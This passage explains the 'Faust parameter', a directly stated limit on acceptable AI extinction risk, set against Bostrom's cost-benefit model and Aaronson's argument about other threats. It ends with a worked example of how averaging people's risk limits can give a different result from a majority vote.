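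A Faust parameter is a break-even probability that someone states directly instead of calculating it from benefits and losses. Someone who sets it at 2% can reject Bostrom's conclusion without finding a mistake in the model, by saying that no number of extra years would justify a higher risk to humanity.

A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that, in Bostrom's simple model, a 2% limit on acceptable risk would be right if a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 40 years and ten months. Someone who accepts that limit but expects AI to cure most diseases must therefore be counting something else, such as the loss of future generations or the wrong of risking other people's lives. Aaronson also counts the protection AI might give against other threats. If survival were all that mattered, a 2% risk from AI would be worth taking only if AI lowered the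 risk from everything else by at least about two percentage points.

This is a good way to test whether someone's limit fits their other beliefs, but it doesn't show that the limit is wrong. People may reasonably be more confident that a 20% risk of extinction is unacceptable than they are in any of the model's numbers.

A society would still have to decide how to combine its members' limits. Suppose 60% of people would accept a risk of up to 0.1%, and the other 40% would accept up to 10%. The average limit is about 4%, so a government that used the average could approve a 3% risk that would fail in a majority vote.
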